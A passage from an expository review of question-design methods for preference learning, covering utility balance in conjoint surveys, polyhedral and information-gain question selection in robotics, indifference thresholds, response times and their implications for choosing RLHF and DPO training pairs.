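With more attributes, two options can be equal in utility and still very different. Suppose a padded sleeve adds 1.2 to a bag's utility and a $30 higher price subtracts 1.2. A bag with a sleeve is then as attractive as a plain bag that costs $30 less, and a question comparing them has both the full factor of 0.25 and a large contrast. Questions about trade-offs can therefore be balanced without reducing the contrast.

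A questionnaire also needs some lopsided questions, because exactly balanced pairs reveal only exchange rates, such as $30 for a sleeve and $15 for a phone pocket. A respondent whose weights were all twice as large would have the same exchange rates and would also split each pair 50:50. The answers therefore contain no information about the overall size of the weights, so the determinant of the information matrix is zero.

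Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, derived the designs with the highest D-efficiency when the researcher can also choose the attribute levels. These designs look much like standard ones, except that the researcher uses one attribute to set the choice probabilities. Price is a natural candidate because it can be adjusted in small steps.

For pairs, the best probabilities follow from the logit formula. Suppose there are K attributes, the adjustable one gives every question the same utility gap z, and the rest follow a standard two-level design. The determinant is then proportional to

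[p(1 − p)]ᴷ z²

An even split helps in estimating all K weights, so p(1 − p) enters K times, but a gap in appeal is needed only to estimate their overall size, so z² enters once. Setting the derivative to zero gives z tanh(z/2) = 2/K. The best split is 92:8 with one attribute, as before, 82:18 with two, 77:23 with three, 70:30 with six and 66:34 with ten. It moves closer to even as the number of attributes grows, but is never exactly even.

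The laptop bags have three attributes, so the target is 77:23. With the earlier weights for the sleeve and price, and 0.6 for the pocket, four questions produce that split. Two of them compare a bag with both features to a plain one. When the bag with both features costs about $14 more, 77% of respondents should choose it, and when it costs about $76 more, 77% should choose the plain one. The other two compare a bag with only the sleeve to a bag with only the pocket, with the sleeve bag $16 cheaper in one question and $46 more expensive in the other. Few respondents would take a $76 premium on a $70 bag seriously, so a real survey would have to settle for a narrower range of prices.

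### How much balance gains in conjoint surveys

Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, kept the attribute levels fixed and weighed utility balance against three older aims: orthogonality (attributes vary independently), level balance (each level appears equally often) and minimal overlap (the options in a question rarely share a level). These aims mostly protect the feature contrasts, so a designer usually has to give up some of the aims to bring the options closer in utility.

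In one of their examples, according to Hauser and Toubia, swapping and relabelling levels raised efficiency by 33%, which would give the same precision with a quarter fewer respondents. In the improved design, 11 of the 15 pairs were balanced, compared with none in the orthogonal design. Hauser and Toubia consider it appropriate that the other four were not.

The gain varies a lot. Hauser and Toubia also simulated the polyhedral method for choice questions, which partly aims at balance, and found it only 3% more efficient than a fixed design.

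The technical appendix to *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (2004) proves that the more accurately people answer, the closer in utility the options should be. The proof covers pairs and uses the sum of the information about each weight as its criterion, which is simpler than the determinant. The result is plausible because, in the one-attribute case, a respondent who answers twice as consistently has weights twice as large and so reaches the 92:8 split at half the contrast.

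### Why balance is a poor rule for ratings

Balance has no statistical advantage in a metric question. The information from a rating has no p(1 − p) factor for balance to increase, so making the two options closer in appeal can only reduce the information by restricting the contrasts between them.

The loss for ratings can be large. In the earlier example with two weights of 2, replacing the contrast (1, 1) with the more balanced (1, 0) made the design about 22% more efficient for choices. For ratings, the same change cuts the determinant from 4 to 1, so the researcher needs twice as many respondents.

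Hauser and Toubia show that exact balance makes the information matrix XᵀX singular, where X has one row for each question's contrast. Exact balance means Xw = 0, so the true answer to every question is zero, whatever the overall size of the weights w. The same matrix is singular for choices, but there a design close to exact balance has the benefit of a higher p(1 − p).

ACA, the best-known system built on utility balance, asks metric questions, for which utility balance has no statistical benefit. Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 respondents, each answering 20 questions about ten product features that ACA's method selected. The resulting design was 26.5% less efficient than a fixed orthogonal one, and the selection also biased the estimates.

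### Near-ties when the goal is to rank correctly

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make a new argument for near-ties in RLHF. Their intuition resembles utility balance, though they cite no conjoint research. Conjoint researchers usually want precise weights, while Zhao and Jun want to predict which answer people prefer in every pair of a fixed collection. For that, they need only the sign of each utility gap.

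Designs that maximize the determinant of the information matrix, or minimize the largest prediction variance, narrow the confidence intervals for each pair's gap in appeal without regard to where those intervals lie. If an interval runs from 1 to 5, the sign of the gap is already settled and more labels for that pair are wasted. An interval from −0.3 to 0.5 is much narrower but includes zero, so the sign is still uncertain.

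To settle a sign, the margin of error has to be smaller than the gap. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of answers, so a gap of 0.1 takes about 100 times as many answers as a gap of 1. This leads to Zhao and Jun's design objective. They choose the share of labels for each pair so as to minimize the largest value, over all pairs, of

√(xᵀH⁻¹x) / |w·x|

The matrix H is the Fisher information per label under those shares. The numerator is proportional to the margin of error on a pair's utility gap, and the denominator is the gap itself. Removing the denominator and setting the p(1 − p) factors equal gives the standard criterion that minimizes the largest prediction variance.

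Near-ties need not get most of the labels, even though the objective requires the most precision on them. Suppose a single attribute has a weight of 1 and two answers differ by 0.1 on it. The information in a choice between them is about 0.0025. A choice between two answers that differ by 2.4 yields 0.44, and it also settles which answer in the near-tie is better, because both choices depend on the same weight. Optimizing the full objective can take advantage of this, since it considers all possible allocations of labels.

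The weights in the formula are unknown, so Zhao and Jun approximate it in rounds. The algorithm starts with a warm-up sample, estimates the weights and recomputes the allocation. After each round it drops the pairs whose estimated gaps exceed a threshold, then halves the threshold. When no pairs are left, it collects a final, non-adaptive sample. The warm-up requires a lower bound on p(1 − p). The method also assumes that no two answers are tied, because no number of labels would determine the sign of the gap between them.

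Zhao and Jun prove that, if the utility gaps are bounded, the leading term in the number of labels is close to the minimum for any method that is reliable on all such problems. The leading quantity in their upper bound is at most 1/(8κ) times that in the lower bound, where κ is the smallest possible value of p(1 − p). This factor is about 1.2 if gaps can reach 2 and about 7 if they can reach 4. The full upper bound also contains logarithmic factors, unspecified constants and a warm-up cost, so it is less useful for forecasting how many labels a company would need.

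They also propose a much simpler greedy rule, which always asks about the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated utility gap|

This is the distance by which the interval still extends past zero on its shorter side. The rule combines two older ones. One of these asks about the pair with the widest interval, as in the APO method of Das and colleagues. The other, uncertainty sampling, asks about the pair with the smallest estimated gap. In this made-up example, each rule picks a different pair:

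| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Margin minus gap | Which rule picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | Widest interval |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Zhao and Jun |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Smallest gap |

Their Theorem 5 compares the greedy rule with the widest-interval rule on a problem with d pairs, each depending on its own weight. One pair has a small gap, ε, and the others all have a gap of 1. The widest-interval rule spreads its labels almost evenly, so it continues to query every pair until the hardest one is settled, and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy rule stops querying a pair once its sign is clear, and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

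This example suits the greedy rule unusually well. No two pairs share a weight, so the only way to learn about the near-tie is to ask about it directly. And if all 100 gaps were 0.1, both rules would need about 10,000 labels.

Aiming to get every sign right also has drawbacks. Finding the better of two answers takes 10,000 times as many labels when the gap between them is 0.01 as when it is 1, yet ranking the closer pair in the wrong order loses almost no reward. The greedy rule may also stop sampling a pair when its gap is known only to lie between 0.1 and 1.9, so anywhere from 52% to 87% of people could prefer the better option. That is enough to rank two products, but a firm forecasting sales needs a narrower estimate. RLHF also uses the sizes of the rewards, not just their order, and Zhao and Jun leave open how meeting their accuracy criterion affects the trained language model.

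### How the greedy rule performed

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They used a small language model, Gemma 2, to convert the text into features without training it further, and fitted only a linear reward to the labels. The algorithms picked pairs in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five rival methods. The determinant-based design did well early and then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. This is what one would expect if the main problem is wide intervals at first and near-ties later.

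In a second test, the learned rewards selected the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models evaluated the selections. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives at three labelling budgets. Its lead over the determinant-based design was fairly small, and some confidence intervals included zero. The experiments reused existing labels, with one fixed label per pair, so nobody answered a near-tie more than once.

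The strongest evidence against simply asking about the closest pairs comes from Zhao and Jun's simulation of their full design algorithm. They generated 60 easy pairs, with gaps between 0.61 and 1 and feature contrasts 1 unit long, and 40 hard pairs, with gaps between about 0.045 and 0.09 and contrasts only 0.15 units long. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the hard pairs, which all tested nearly the same combination of weights, and learned little about anything else. It settled far fewer signs than any other method, including random selection. Zhao and Jun's algorithm settled the most, at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. But it was designed to optimize a measure close to this one, and 20,000 labels for 100 pairs is 200 per pair, far more than most RLHF projects could afford.

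### The case for clear differences

Several other groups select training data for RLHF and DPO in the opposite way, keeping the prompts whose answers differ most in reward. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a refinement called preference variance. They generate several answers to each prompt, use a reward model to calculate the probability that each answer would beat each of the others, and take the variance of these probabilities. Preference variance is close to zero for a prompt such as "Are you an AI assistant?", where the answers are all similar. It is high for a prompt that asks how to hack a computer, because some answers comply and others refuse.

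The average of p over all ordered pairs is one half, so preference variance is the average of (p − ½)², which equals 0.25 minus the average of p(1 − p). Choosing the prompts with the highest preference variance therefore means choosing those with the lowest average p(1 − p), the exact reverse of utility balance.

Guo and colleagues justify this with a theorem about the gradient, which determines how far each training step moves the model. According to the theorem, its size for a given prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the preference variance under the model in training. Taken literally, the bound can't hold for ordinary labelled data. DPO starts with a model that scores all answers equally, so this preference variance is zero, which would make the gradient zero too, and training would never begin. A second theorem uses the external reward model's preference variance and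 adds error terms, but at the start of training these can easily be larger than the variance, which never exceeds 0.25.

A simpler argument supports their method better. One answer pulls the estimated weights by (y − p)x, where p is the model's current prediction, ½ at the start. If people split evenly on a pair, the pulls cancel out on average. If 95% of people agree, the average pull is 0.95 − ½ = 0.45 times the contrast x. Preference variance averages the square of this difference from ½, using the reward model's probability instead of the share of people. Prompts with high preference variance should therefore move the model furthest at first, particularly if their responses also differ a lot in content.

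Guo and colleagues trained two language models with DPO, separately on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, and a random half. The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which an automatic judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer, after correcting for length.

| Model and source of prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
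|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The highest half came first every time, beating the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points. It also came first in all four cases on a second benchmark, where the lowest half beat the random half twice.

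Choosing prompts by preference variance also did better than choosing those with the largest difference in reward, in all six combinations of dataset and reward model that Guo and colleagues tried. This is probably because one terrible answer is enough to produce a huge difference in reward. If the other four answers are equally good, six of the ten pairs are toss-ups, and the preference variance can't exceed 0.1. In two of the six combinations, the prompts with the largest differences did worse on the length-corrected measure than those with the lowest preference variance, so not every way of selecting for clear differences helps.

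Guo and colleagues trained a model on the tenth of UltraFeedback with the highest preference variance, and it scored 34.3%, against 32.5% for a model trained on the full dataset. They describe the labels as human, but GPT-4 produced them. They report no result for a random tenth, so some of the gain may come from training on less data.

In the experiments with half of the prompts, the reward model that measured preference variance was also used to label the better answer. These experiments therefore show which examples are most useful for training once the labels are known, whereas Fisher information measures how much a researcher can expect to learn from asking for a label. If a reward model correctly gives one answer a 98% chance of winning, the pair may be an excellent training example, but a person paid to label it will rarely choose the other answer. A near-tie is worth paying for if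 the two answers differ substantially and people can judge them as reliably as the logit model assumes.

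## What happens when people cannot tell the options apart?

Under the logit choice model, people often pick the worse of two similar options only because the utility gap is small relative to the noise in their answers. The model assumes this noise is equally large in every question. If people guess when a comparison is hard, or don't notice the difference, a near-tie is less informative than its Fisher information under the model suggests.

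Roboticists found that a popular rule for choosing questions gave its highest score to pairs of identical options. Marketing researchers had published a similar rule 13 years earlier, with a safeguard against such pairs.

### Cutting down the possible part-worths

The polyhedral method of Toubia and colleagues treats each answer as a fact about the respondent's part-worths. If someone picks bag A over bag B, the software discards every combination of part-worths that would make B more attractive than A. The remaining combinations form a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, and each new answer removes another piece of it.

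Suppose the answers so far show that a padded sleeve is worth between $10 and $40 to a respondent and a phone pocket between $0 and $10. The remaining region is a rectangle 30 wide and 10 high. The software then designs the next question in four steps.

1. It finds the centre of the region, which here is $25 for the sleeve and $5 for the pocket. In an irregular region it uses the *analytic centre*, the point with the largest product of distances to the faces.
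2. It approximates the region with an ellipsoid and finds the longest axis, which is the direction of greatest uncertainty. Here that is the value of the sleeve.
3. It finds the two points where this axis meets the boundary. One represents a person who values the sleeve at $10, and the other a person who values it at $40.
4. It designs the product that each of these people would like best on the same budget, with every feature priced at its value at the centre.

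The result is roughly a choice between a bag with a sleeve and a plain bag that costs $25 less. Either answer halves the range for the sleeve. If the respondent takes the sleeve, the next question raises the price difference to $32.50. The second answer narrows the sleeve's range to $7.50, so the third question is about the pocket.

Toubia and colleagues call this *choice balance*. The respondent usually has a clear preference, even though the researcher can't predict it. Someone who values the sleeve at $38 should be fairly comfortable paying $25 for it, and only a person at the centre of the region is indifferent. Toubia and colleagues therefore expected little fatigue and saw none in their study of executive education, where 95% of the people who started the choice questions finished them. But the region shrinks with each answer, so the respondent's true part-worths get closer to the centre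 and the later questions get harder.

The cuts also assume that people make no mistakes. At the earlier figure of 0.04 units of utility per dollar, someone who values the sleeve at $30 would pay $25 for it only 55% of the time. The other 45% of the time, the software would discard the true value and aim all its later questions at the wrong part of the range. Researchers can still estimate the part-worths with a method that allows for errors, but they will have asked less informative questions.

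Toubia and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy by simulating 1,000 respondents in each of several conditions, with 16 questions of four products each. They compared polyhedral questions with random questions, a fixed orthogonal design and aggregate customization. The table shows the average error in the part-worths estimated with hierarchical Bayes, a method that borrows information from other respondents.

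| Respondents | Polyhedral | Random | Orthogonal | Customized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, similar tastes | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Accurate, varied tastes | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Error-prone, similar tastes | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Error-prone, varied tastes | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Polyhedral questions had the smallest error when people answered accurately and the largest when they did not, although the types of question differed little for error-prone respondents. In *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) responded with a version that allows for response errors both when selecting questions and when estimating part-worths.

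### Cutting down the possible reward weights

The robotics counterpart is volume removal, which *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied to autonomous driving. The software starts by treating all reward weights inside a ball of radius 1 as equally likely. When a person prefers one drive to another, it multiplies the density at each point by the probability that someone with those weights would give that answer. Weights that make the answer unlikely therefore lose density but aren't ruled out, so one wrong answer does less harm than in the original polyhedral method.

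Because the software does not rescale the densities to add up to 1, their total, the "volume", falls after every answer. To find the question that should remove the most volume, the software draws a sample of weights from the current belief and adjusts the steering and acceleration in two simulated drives until the expected loss of volume stops rising. Generating drives this way led to faster learning than choosing from a ready-made set or not selecting questions actively.

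For a pair of drives, let P be the probability that the person picks the first one, averaged over the current belief. That answer would remove a share 1 − P of the volume, and the other answer would remove a share P. The expected loss is therefore

P(1 − P) + (1 − P)P = 2P(1 − P)

The volume removal score is largest when P is one half. That can happen because half of the plausible people strongly prefer the first drive and the other half the second, or because everyone is indifferent. Volume removal gives both kinds of question the same score.

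Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, showed that this flaw extends to the extreme case. With K options, the expected loss is 1 minus the sum of the squared average probabilities. Those probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/K, and the loss can't exceed 1 − 1/K. If all K options are identical, each has a probability of exactly 1/K whatever the person's weights, so the question reaches this maximum. It also reveals nothing. (The published proof squares the probabilities before averaging them, which doesn't match the objective, but the bound is the same.)

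Volume removal had worked in practice because its search usually failed to find the true optimum. The objective has many local peaks, and the software tended to stop at one where the drives differed.

A question can also be useless without being completely trivial. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a household robot knows only that its owner wants it to reach for plates at between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal may lead the robot to ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better, because the answer divides the range in half. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, a later journal article by Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), makes the same point with a car that asks whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

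A choice between 2 and 8 metres per second would divide the range at the same place. Suppose each metre per second away from a person's ideal speed lowers utility by one unit. Someone whose ideal is 3 metres per second would pick the slower speed 98% of the time from the wide pair, but only 55% of the time from the narrow one. If people never made mistakes, both pairs would reveal the same amount about their preferences.

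Polyhedral conjoint has some protection against pairs that are hard to tell apart. It builds the two products for people whose preferences lie at opposite ends of the longest axis, which tends to make the products different, and it rejects identical products. If it can't find distinct products after several attempts, it stops asking questions. Conjoint attributes also usually have only a few levels, whereas a robot can vary its speed by any amount.

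### Robot uncertainty minus human uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. They write it as a difference:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for an outcome that is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, which represents how unsure the person is. The best questions are easy for the person to answer, but their answers are hard for the robot to predict.

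The cautious and hurried types from the start, each with a probability of 50%, show how the two rules differ. If the types prefer opposite drives by the same utility gap, the robot's uncertainty is 1 bit, whatever the size of that gap.

| Utility gap | Chance of picking own favourite | Person's uncertainty | Information gain | Expected volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 |
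| 1 | 73% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.5 |

If respondents never make mistakes, they have no uncertainty about their answers, so information gain depends only on how unpredictable the answer is to the researcher. Maximizing it then leads to choice balance, the rule used in the polyhedral method, which Toubia and colleagues also justified with an entropy argument. Choice balance is therefore the right rule for such respondents. Bıyık and colleagues, who cite no conjoint studies, added a term for the respondent's uncertainty, which is needed when people make mistakes.

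Information gain is also closely related to Fisher information. Once the robot has a fairly precise estimate of the weights, the gain is approximately ½p(1 − p)xᵀΣx, using natural logarithms. This is half the quantity in Stanford's rule for sequential designs, so both rules rank questions in the same order. The factor p(1 − p) then favours questions that the person finds hard, as long as the feature contrast is large. Information gain therefore favours easy questions mainly at the start, when very different weights are still plausible.

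Simulations by Bıyık and colleagues support this. They tested both rules on an abstract control problem, a simulated car, a robot that tosses objects into baskets and a robot arm that reaches around obstacles. Simulated people with 100 different sets of weights answered the questions. Information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in all four tasks and to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. But it led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did, so its questions were easier than volume removal's largely because it avoided the unusually hard ones.

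Bıyık and colleagues also ran two user studies. In one, 15 people judged the simulated car and tossing robot. In the other, 12 people judged a real Fetch robot, which has an arm on a wheeled base. Participants began by ranking the features in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one. After each question they rated on a seven-point scale how easy the choice was, and said whether they could tell the options apart.

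People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs they could not distinguish, and the difference between the rules was significant for the car and the tossing robot. At the end, participants in the simulations saw two trajectories, each optimized for the reward learned under one of the rules. On average, they significantly preferred the trajectory based on information gain. The Fetch study left out this comparison because the optimization would have taken too long.

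These results show that information gain is the better rule, but not that easy questions make people more accurate. The robot would learn nothing from an indistinguishable pair even if the person answered carefully and honestly. Nobody could count the participants' mistakes either, because their true weights were unknown. Information gain estimates a person's uncertainty with the logit model, which assumes constant noise. If people answer some kinds of question more carelessly than others, the formula won't account for it unless the choice model does.

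Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop asking questions. From each question's information gain they subtract a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and they end the session when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. They prove that this is optimal, because if even the best available question gives a net loss, a longer series of questions would lose even more on average. They also tried a penalty that favours pairs in which one feature differs much more than the others. Such pairs should be easier to understand, but they reveal less about how people trade one feature against another.

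### Letting people answer "About Equal"

Another solution is to let people say that they can't choose. Bıyık and colleagues added an "About Equal" answer to their simulations, using a model from Krishnan (1977), in *Incorporating Thresholds of Indifference in Probabilistic Choice Models*, a paper in the journal Management Science. Krishnan assumed that people notice a difference in utility only if it exceeds a threshold δ, the *minimum perceivable difference*. Adding the threshold to the logit formula gives

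P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − [u(A) − u(B)]))

The formula for B is the same with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability goes to "About Equal". If δ is zero, nobody ever gives that answer and the model becomes the ordinary logit. With δ = 1, the value that Bıyık and colleagues used, the answers divide like this:

| Utility gap in favour of A | A | About Equal | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
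| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| 3 | 88% | 10% | 2% |

Krishnan tested the model on how commuters travelled to the train from Lindenwold, New Jersey, to Philadelphia. The model predicted the choices of commuters left out of the estimation significantly better than the ordinary logit.

Removing the "About Equal" answer can greatly increase the number of responses a survey needs. If two options are almost equal in utility and δ is 1, 46% of people see no difference between them, and a survey that forces them to choose will record their guesses as preferences. It then needs about 86% more responses to measure the small difference in utility as precisely as a survey that includes "About Equal". This assumes that people choose "About Equal" only when they see no difference. If they also choose it to avoid thinking about difficult questions, the researcher will wrongly count them as indifferent.

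In the simulations, "About Equal" reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning for both rules. "About Equal" answers were also informative, because they show that the two rewards are probably close. When Bıyık and colleagues discarded them, learning slowed in three of the four tasks. The option still helped when the software had to learn each person's threshold. But the simulated people followed Krishnan's model exactly, and the user studies offered only forced choices.

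The third answer also stops identical options from being the optimum for volume removal, but with δ = 1 they still score 0.64, and no question can score more than 0.67. Their information gain is zero.

Krishnan's model covers pairs. Longer lists are harder to model because indifference doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. A person may see no difference between 4 and 5 metres per second, or between 5 and 6, but notice the difference between 4 and 6. *Thresholds and Transitivity in Stochastic Consumer Choice* extended the model to more than two options in the 1980s. Bıyık and colleagues used only pairs because, with three or more trajectories, the person would also have to say which ones seemed equal.

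The threshold may also differ between people and situations. *Thresholds and Indifference in Stated Choice Surveys* allows for this, and reports that leaving out real thresholds can cause errors in estimates and predictions.

### Do hard questions make people less consistent?

A threshold could make people's answers to near-ties worse than the logit model predicts. The noise might also grow because people get confused or stop trying. For the same feature contrast, an answer to a 50:50 question carries 2.4 times as much Fisher information as an answer to an 88:12 question. Information falls with the square of the noise, so this advantage disappears if answers to the 50:50 question are about 54% noisier. Hauser and Toubia put the extra response error in ACA at 16%, well below that level, though ACA asks for ratings rather than choices.

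Extra noise also biases the weights if the researcher ignores it. When the utility gap is 1 and the noise is at its usual level, 73% of people choose the better option. If the question doubles the noise, only 62% do, and a model that assumes constant noise will estimate the gap as 0.5.

In *The Cost of Thinking* (1980), the marketing researcher Steven Shugan argued that comparing products takes mental effort and that close alternatives take more of it. But people may not make that effort. In *Optimal Effort in Consumer Choice* (2001), Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest modelled a person who glances at two products, decides how hard to think and then forms a rough estimate of each product's utility, which is more accurate the harder they think. If the products are nearly equal, the person loses little by choosing the worse one, so there is less reason to think. But a little more thought may also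 do more to reveal which is better. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether people spend more or less effort on near-ties.

Conlon and colleagues tested this in a conjoint study in which people chose between two restaurants described by 3, 6 or 12 attributes. Response time, their measure of effort, rose steadily as the estimated utility gap shrank. People also took longer when there were more attributes or when they were more interested in the choice. So people did not just give up on near-ties. If the extra time made them more accurate, as the model assumes, the noise might even have been smaller on the hardest questions.

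Other evidence suggests that taking longer doesn't fully compensate for the difficulty. In *Attribute Conflict and Preference Uncertainty*, Fischer, Luce and Jia (2000) studied how people judge single options whose attributes conflict, such as a product that is very good in one respect and poor in another. More conflict made judgments slower and response errors larger, while very high or very low attribute values made judgments faster and more accurate. The options that took longest to judge also tended to have the largest errors.

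This is a problem for balanced choice questions. The best ones offer two options with nearly equal utility but very different features, such as a sleeve against $30, so people must weigh a big advantage against a big disadvantage. But Fischer and colleagues asked about one option at a time, so their result doesn't show how much noisier people's choices between two such options would be.

Fischer and colleagues found that a slow judgment often indicated a hard item, but that there was also a separate trade-off between effort and accuracy across participants. A slow answer could therefore come from a confused person or a careful one, so researchers should compare it with the same person's usual speed.

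Several conjoint researchers have put response times into the choice model. *Response latencies in the analysis of conjoint choice experiments* (Haaijer and colleagues, 2000) used them to scale the error variances and correlations in a probit model, so that the noise could differ between answers. The model fitted the data better and predicted new choices better, even without response times for the new choices. This is good evidence that constant noise is a poor assumption. *Means matter, but variance matter too* (Rose and Black, 2006) found that response times were related to how widely preferences seemed to vary, as well as to their averages, so some apparent differences in taste may be differences in attention.

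Economists have asked the same question about surveys used to value public goods such as parks. DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, studied how the complexity of a set of options affects how consistently people choose. Researchers usually infer difficulty from a question's design, but *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* asked respondents to rate the difficulty of each choice, much as Bıyık and colleagues did in their work with robots.

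In *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (2008), Jordan Louviere and colleagues found that people answered less consistently when the design was more statistically efficient, so some of the calculated gain is lost in practice. This matters most for the designs in the previous two sections, whose efficiency calculations all hold the noise constant. An efficient design can still give more precise estimates than a standard one, even with less consistent answers.

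### Ties, disagreement and response times in RLHF

The methods for choosing RLHF and DPO questions described earlier also assume constant noise, but they choose very different pairs for annotators to label. The greedy rule of Zhao and Jun (2026) collects more labels on near-ties that are still unsettled, while Guo and colleagues (2025) train on prompts whose answers differ clearly. A perceptual threshold would hurt the greedy rule much more. With δ = 1 and forced choices, settling the sign of a very small gap takes about 60% more labels than the logit model predicts. Zhao and Jun's tests on real data could not detect this effect, because each pair had one fixed label.

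Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of how hard the options are to tell apart. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If all the pairs were equally hard, each annotator would have given the more popular answer about 84% of the time. The same average could come from a mixture of obvious pairs and pairs where annotators were guessing. Annotators may also disagree because they want different things, so low agreement doesn't prove that a pair is hard. To separate difficulty from differences in preference, a company could show the same pair to the same person twice.

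DPO researchers have adopted an equivalent of Krishnan's threshold from another source. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula that the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967. It is the same as Krishnan's if its tie parameter equals exp(δ). When Chen and colleagues trained models for translation and summarization, adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO as if one answer had won made the models worse, but versions of DPO that recognized ties could use the same pairs without this loss. Collecting tie labels therefore seems better than forcing annotators to pick a winner, at least for these tasks.

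Response times may be most useful on easy questions. When nearly everyone would choose the same answer, one more choice adds little information, but a very quick choice still suggests a large gap between the options. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) combined choices and response times in a model where people accumulate evidence until they decide, which takes less time when the gap is wide. They proved that, for linear rewards, the estimation error from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially if response times are included.

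They tested the method on preferences between images, which people can take in quickly. Two long chatbot answers can take minutes to read, so most of the response time may come from reading rather than from difficulty choosing. Conlon and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale, since restaurants with 12 attributes took longer to compare than those with 3. An RLHF team would need to adjust for length and for each annotator's reading speed before treating a slow answer as a sign of a near-tie.

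## Does choosing questions from earlier answers bias the estimates?

An adaptive survey picks each question using the respondent's earlier answers, and those answers contain mistakes. If a mistake makes two products look equally attractive, software that searches for balanced pairs will tend to pick them. The estimates can then be wrong in a consistent direction, which is called endogeneity bias, and surveying more people doesn't correct it.

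Hauser and Toubia reported this bias in Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA) in 2005. Two years later, Qing Liu, Thomas Otter and Greg Allenby replied that an analyst can ignore how the questions were chosen once the data are collected. Their argument is sound, but it applies only if the model is correct and the analyst has a complete record of the answers.

### An example with two features

Suppose that, on a rating scale, a padded sleeve is worth 2 points to a respondent and a phone pocket is worth 1. The first question is how much better a bag with only the sleeve is than one with only the pocket. The true answer is 1, but the respondent errs by +2 or −2 with equal probability, so answers 3 or −1. The software then looks for another pair close in appeal, and pairs a plain bag with one that has whichever feature now seems less valuable. For simplicity, the second answer contains no error.

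| Error in first answer | First answer | Second question | Second answer | Estimate for sleeve | Estimate for pocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3 | Pocket | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| −2 | −1 | Sleeve | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 1 | | | 3 | 2 |

On average, each estimate is 1 point too high. That error is 50% of the sleeve's true value and 100% of the pocket's, so the pocket's estimated value is also too high relative to the sleeve's.

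A fixed second question would not have this effect. If the software always asked about the pocket, it would estimate the sleeve at 4 or 0, which averages to the correct 2. The adaptive rule always asks about the feature whose estimate the error pushed down, so it corrects that estimate and leaves the other one too high.

In this example, the adaptive rule is no less accurate for any one respondent. Under either rule, one estimate is off by 2 points and the other is exact. But the adaptive rule's errors are always +2, so they don't cancel out in an average over many respondents the way errors of +2 and −2 do.

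Hauser and Toubia prove the general result for two features in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix*. Both estimated part-worths rise by the same amount, so the smaller one rises more in proportion. The proof's closing sentence reverses this, but the inequality above it is clear. The bias appears only if errors are large enough to change which feature looks less valuable. With errors of +0.5 and −0.5, the software would always ask about the pocket, and the estimates would be right on average.

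### The winner's curse

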